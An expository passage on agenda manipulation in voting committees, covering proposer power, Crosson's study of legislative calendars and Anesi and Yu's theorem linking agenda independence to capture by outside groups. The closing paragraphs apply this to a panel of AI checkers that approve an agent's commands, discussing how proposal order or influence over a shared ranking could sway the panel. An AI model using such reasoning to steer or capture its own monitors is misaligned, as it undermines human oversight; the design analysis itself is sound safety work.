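Another rule lets the proposer write the proposals but has someone else decide their order. Suppose the proposer submits y, x and w, and the committee draws the order at random. If members are short-sighted, only one of the six orders leads to w, so the proposer's chance of getting its favorite falls from certainty to one in six. If members are far-sighted and know the order, w never wins, and x, y and z each result from two of the six orders.

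The proposer still controls the list and can leave out anything it doesn't want. The rule is also useless for much practical work, because the steps have to be done in a particular order. An agent can't test a program before writing it, or repair a fault before finding it.

If a person rather than a lottery sets the order of proposals, that person gains power too. *Stalemate in the States* (Crosson 2019) studies American state legislatures where majority-party leaders control the voting calendar. A leader who can decide when a bill comes up can also keep it from coming up at all, so the rule in effect adds another veto holder. An extra veto can only shrink the set of changes that can pass, and if the leader dislikes most of the changes others want, the result is stalemate.

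### When the agenda doesn't matter

Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that the conditions that protect a committee from agenda manipulation also expose it to influence from outside interests.

In the model, a committee chooses one policy from a fixed list in each period through a series of votes, each between two policies. Members aren't sure how well each policy works. Trying a policy may change their opinion of it but not of the others. How a member ranks two policies depends only on the committee's current opinions of those two.

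The committee is *agenda-independent* if a different agenda would never change its choice, whatever the members had learned so far. This requires that there always be a policy that beats every other in a majority vote. The committee is *prone to capture* if an outside group can push its favorite policy in some periods, by whatever means, and so increase the number of times the committee is expected to have used it by some later date, without reducing that number for any other date. Anesi and Yu prove that every agenda-independent committee is prone to capture.

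Suppose an interest group wants policy A, and the committee left to itself would choose B, then A, then A over three periods. The group intervenes once and gets the committee to choose A in the first period. In the second period, the members have learned something new only about A. B beat every other policy before, so it still beats all of them except perhaps A, and the committee must choose A or B.

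- If it chooses A, the group already has the two uses of A that it would have had without intervening.
- If it chooses B, the members have now tried A and B once each. They know exactly what they would have known without the push, so they choose A in the third period, and the group again gets two.

The full proof, a *coupling argument*, extends this to any number of periods and to policies with uncertain results. It compares two committees, one pushed and one left alone, and assumes that the first trial of any policy gives both the same result, as does the second trial, and so on. If both committees have used A equally often, they have also made the same other choices and learned the same things. So if the committee left alone chooses A next, the pushed committee does too, and it can never fall behind in its use of A.

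When majority preferences form a cycle, forcing a policy through can backfire. In Anesi and Yu's example, three members choose between a safe policy and two risky ones, and an interest group favors one of the risky ones. Without interference, the committee would try the other risky policy once, find it disappointing, and then use the group's favorite in every later period. If the group forces its favorite through in the first period, the trial lowers the third member's estimate of that policy from 3.1 to about 2.9, just below the safe policy's 3. A majority now prefers the safe policy to both alternatives, so the committee switches to it and never learns anything more. The group gets its policy only in the first period, whereas it would otherwise have had it in every period after the first.

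An outside group's push may still succeed in a committee with majority cycles. The group loses only the guarantee that the push won't backfire. The theorem doesn't show how much a group gains, or whether the gain justifies the push.

The result carries over only partly to a panel of AI checkers. If the checkers don't learn from one verdict to the next, someone who sways one verdict gains only that verdict. The effect could last longer if the panel treats past approvals as precedents, or if its designers retrain it on the results. But approving one command might then change how the panel judges similar commands, which the model rules out. The model's committee can also choose any policy on the list, while a panel can only rule on what the agent proposes.

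A simpler form of the trade-off doesn't depend on learning. Designers could prevent majority cycles by making every checker use the same ranking. The panel would then behave like a single consistent gatekeeper, and the order of proposals could no longer lead it into a loss it would recognize. But anyone who influenced that ranking would influence every vote, whereas with independent checkers they would have to win over a majority.
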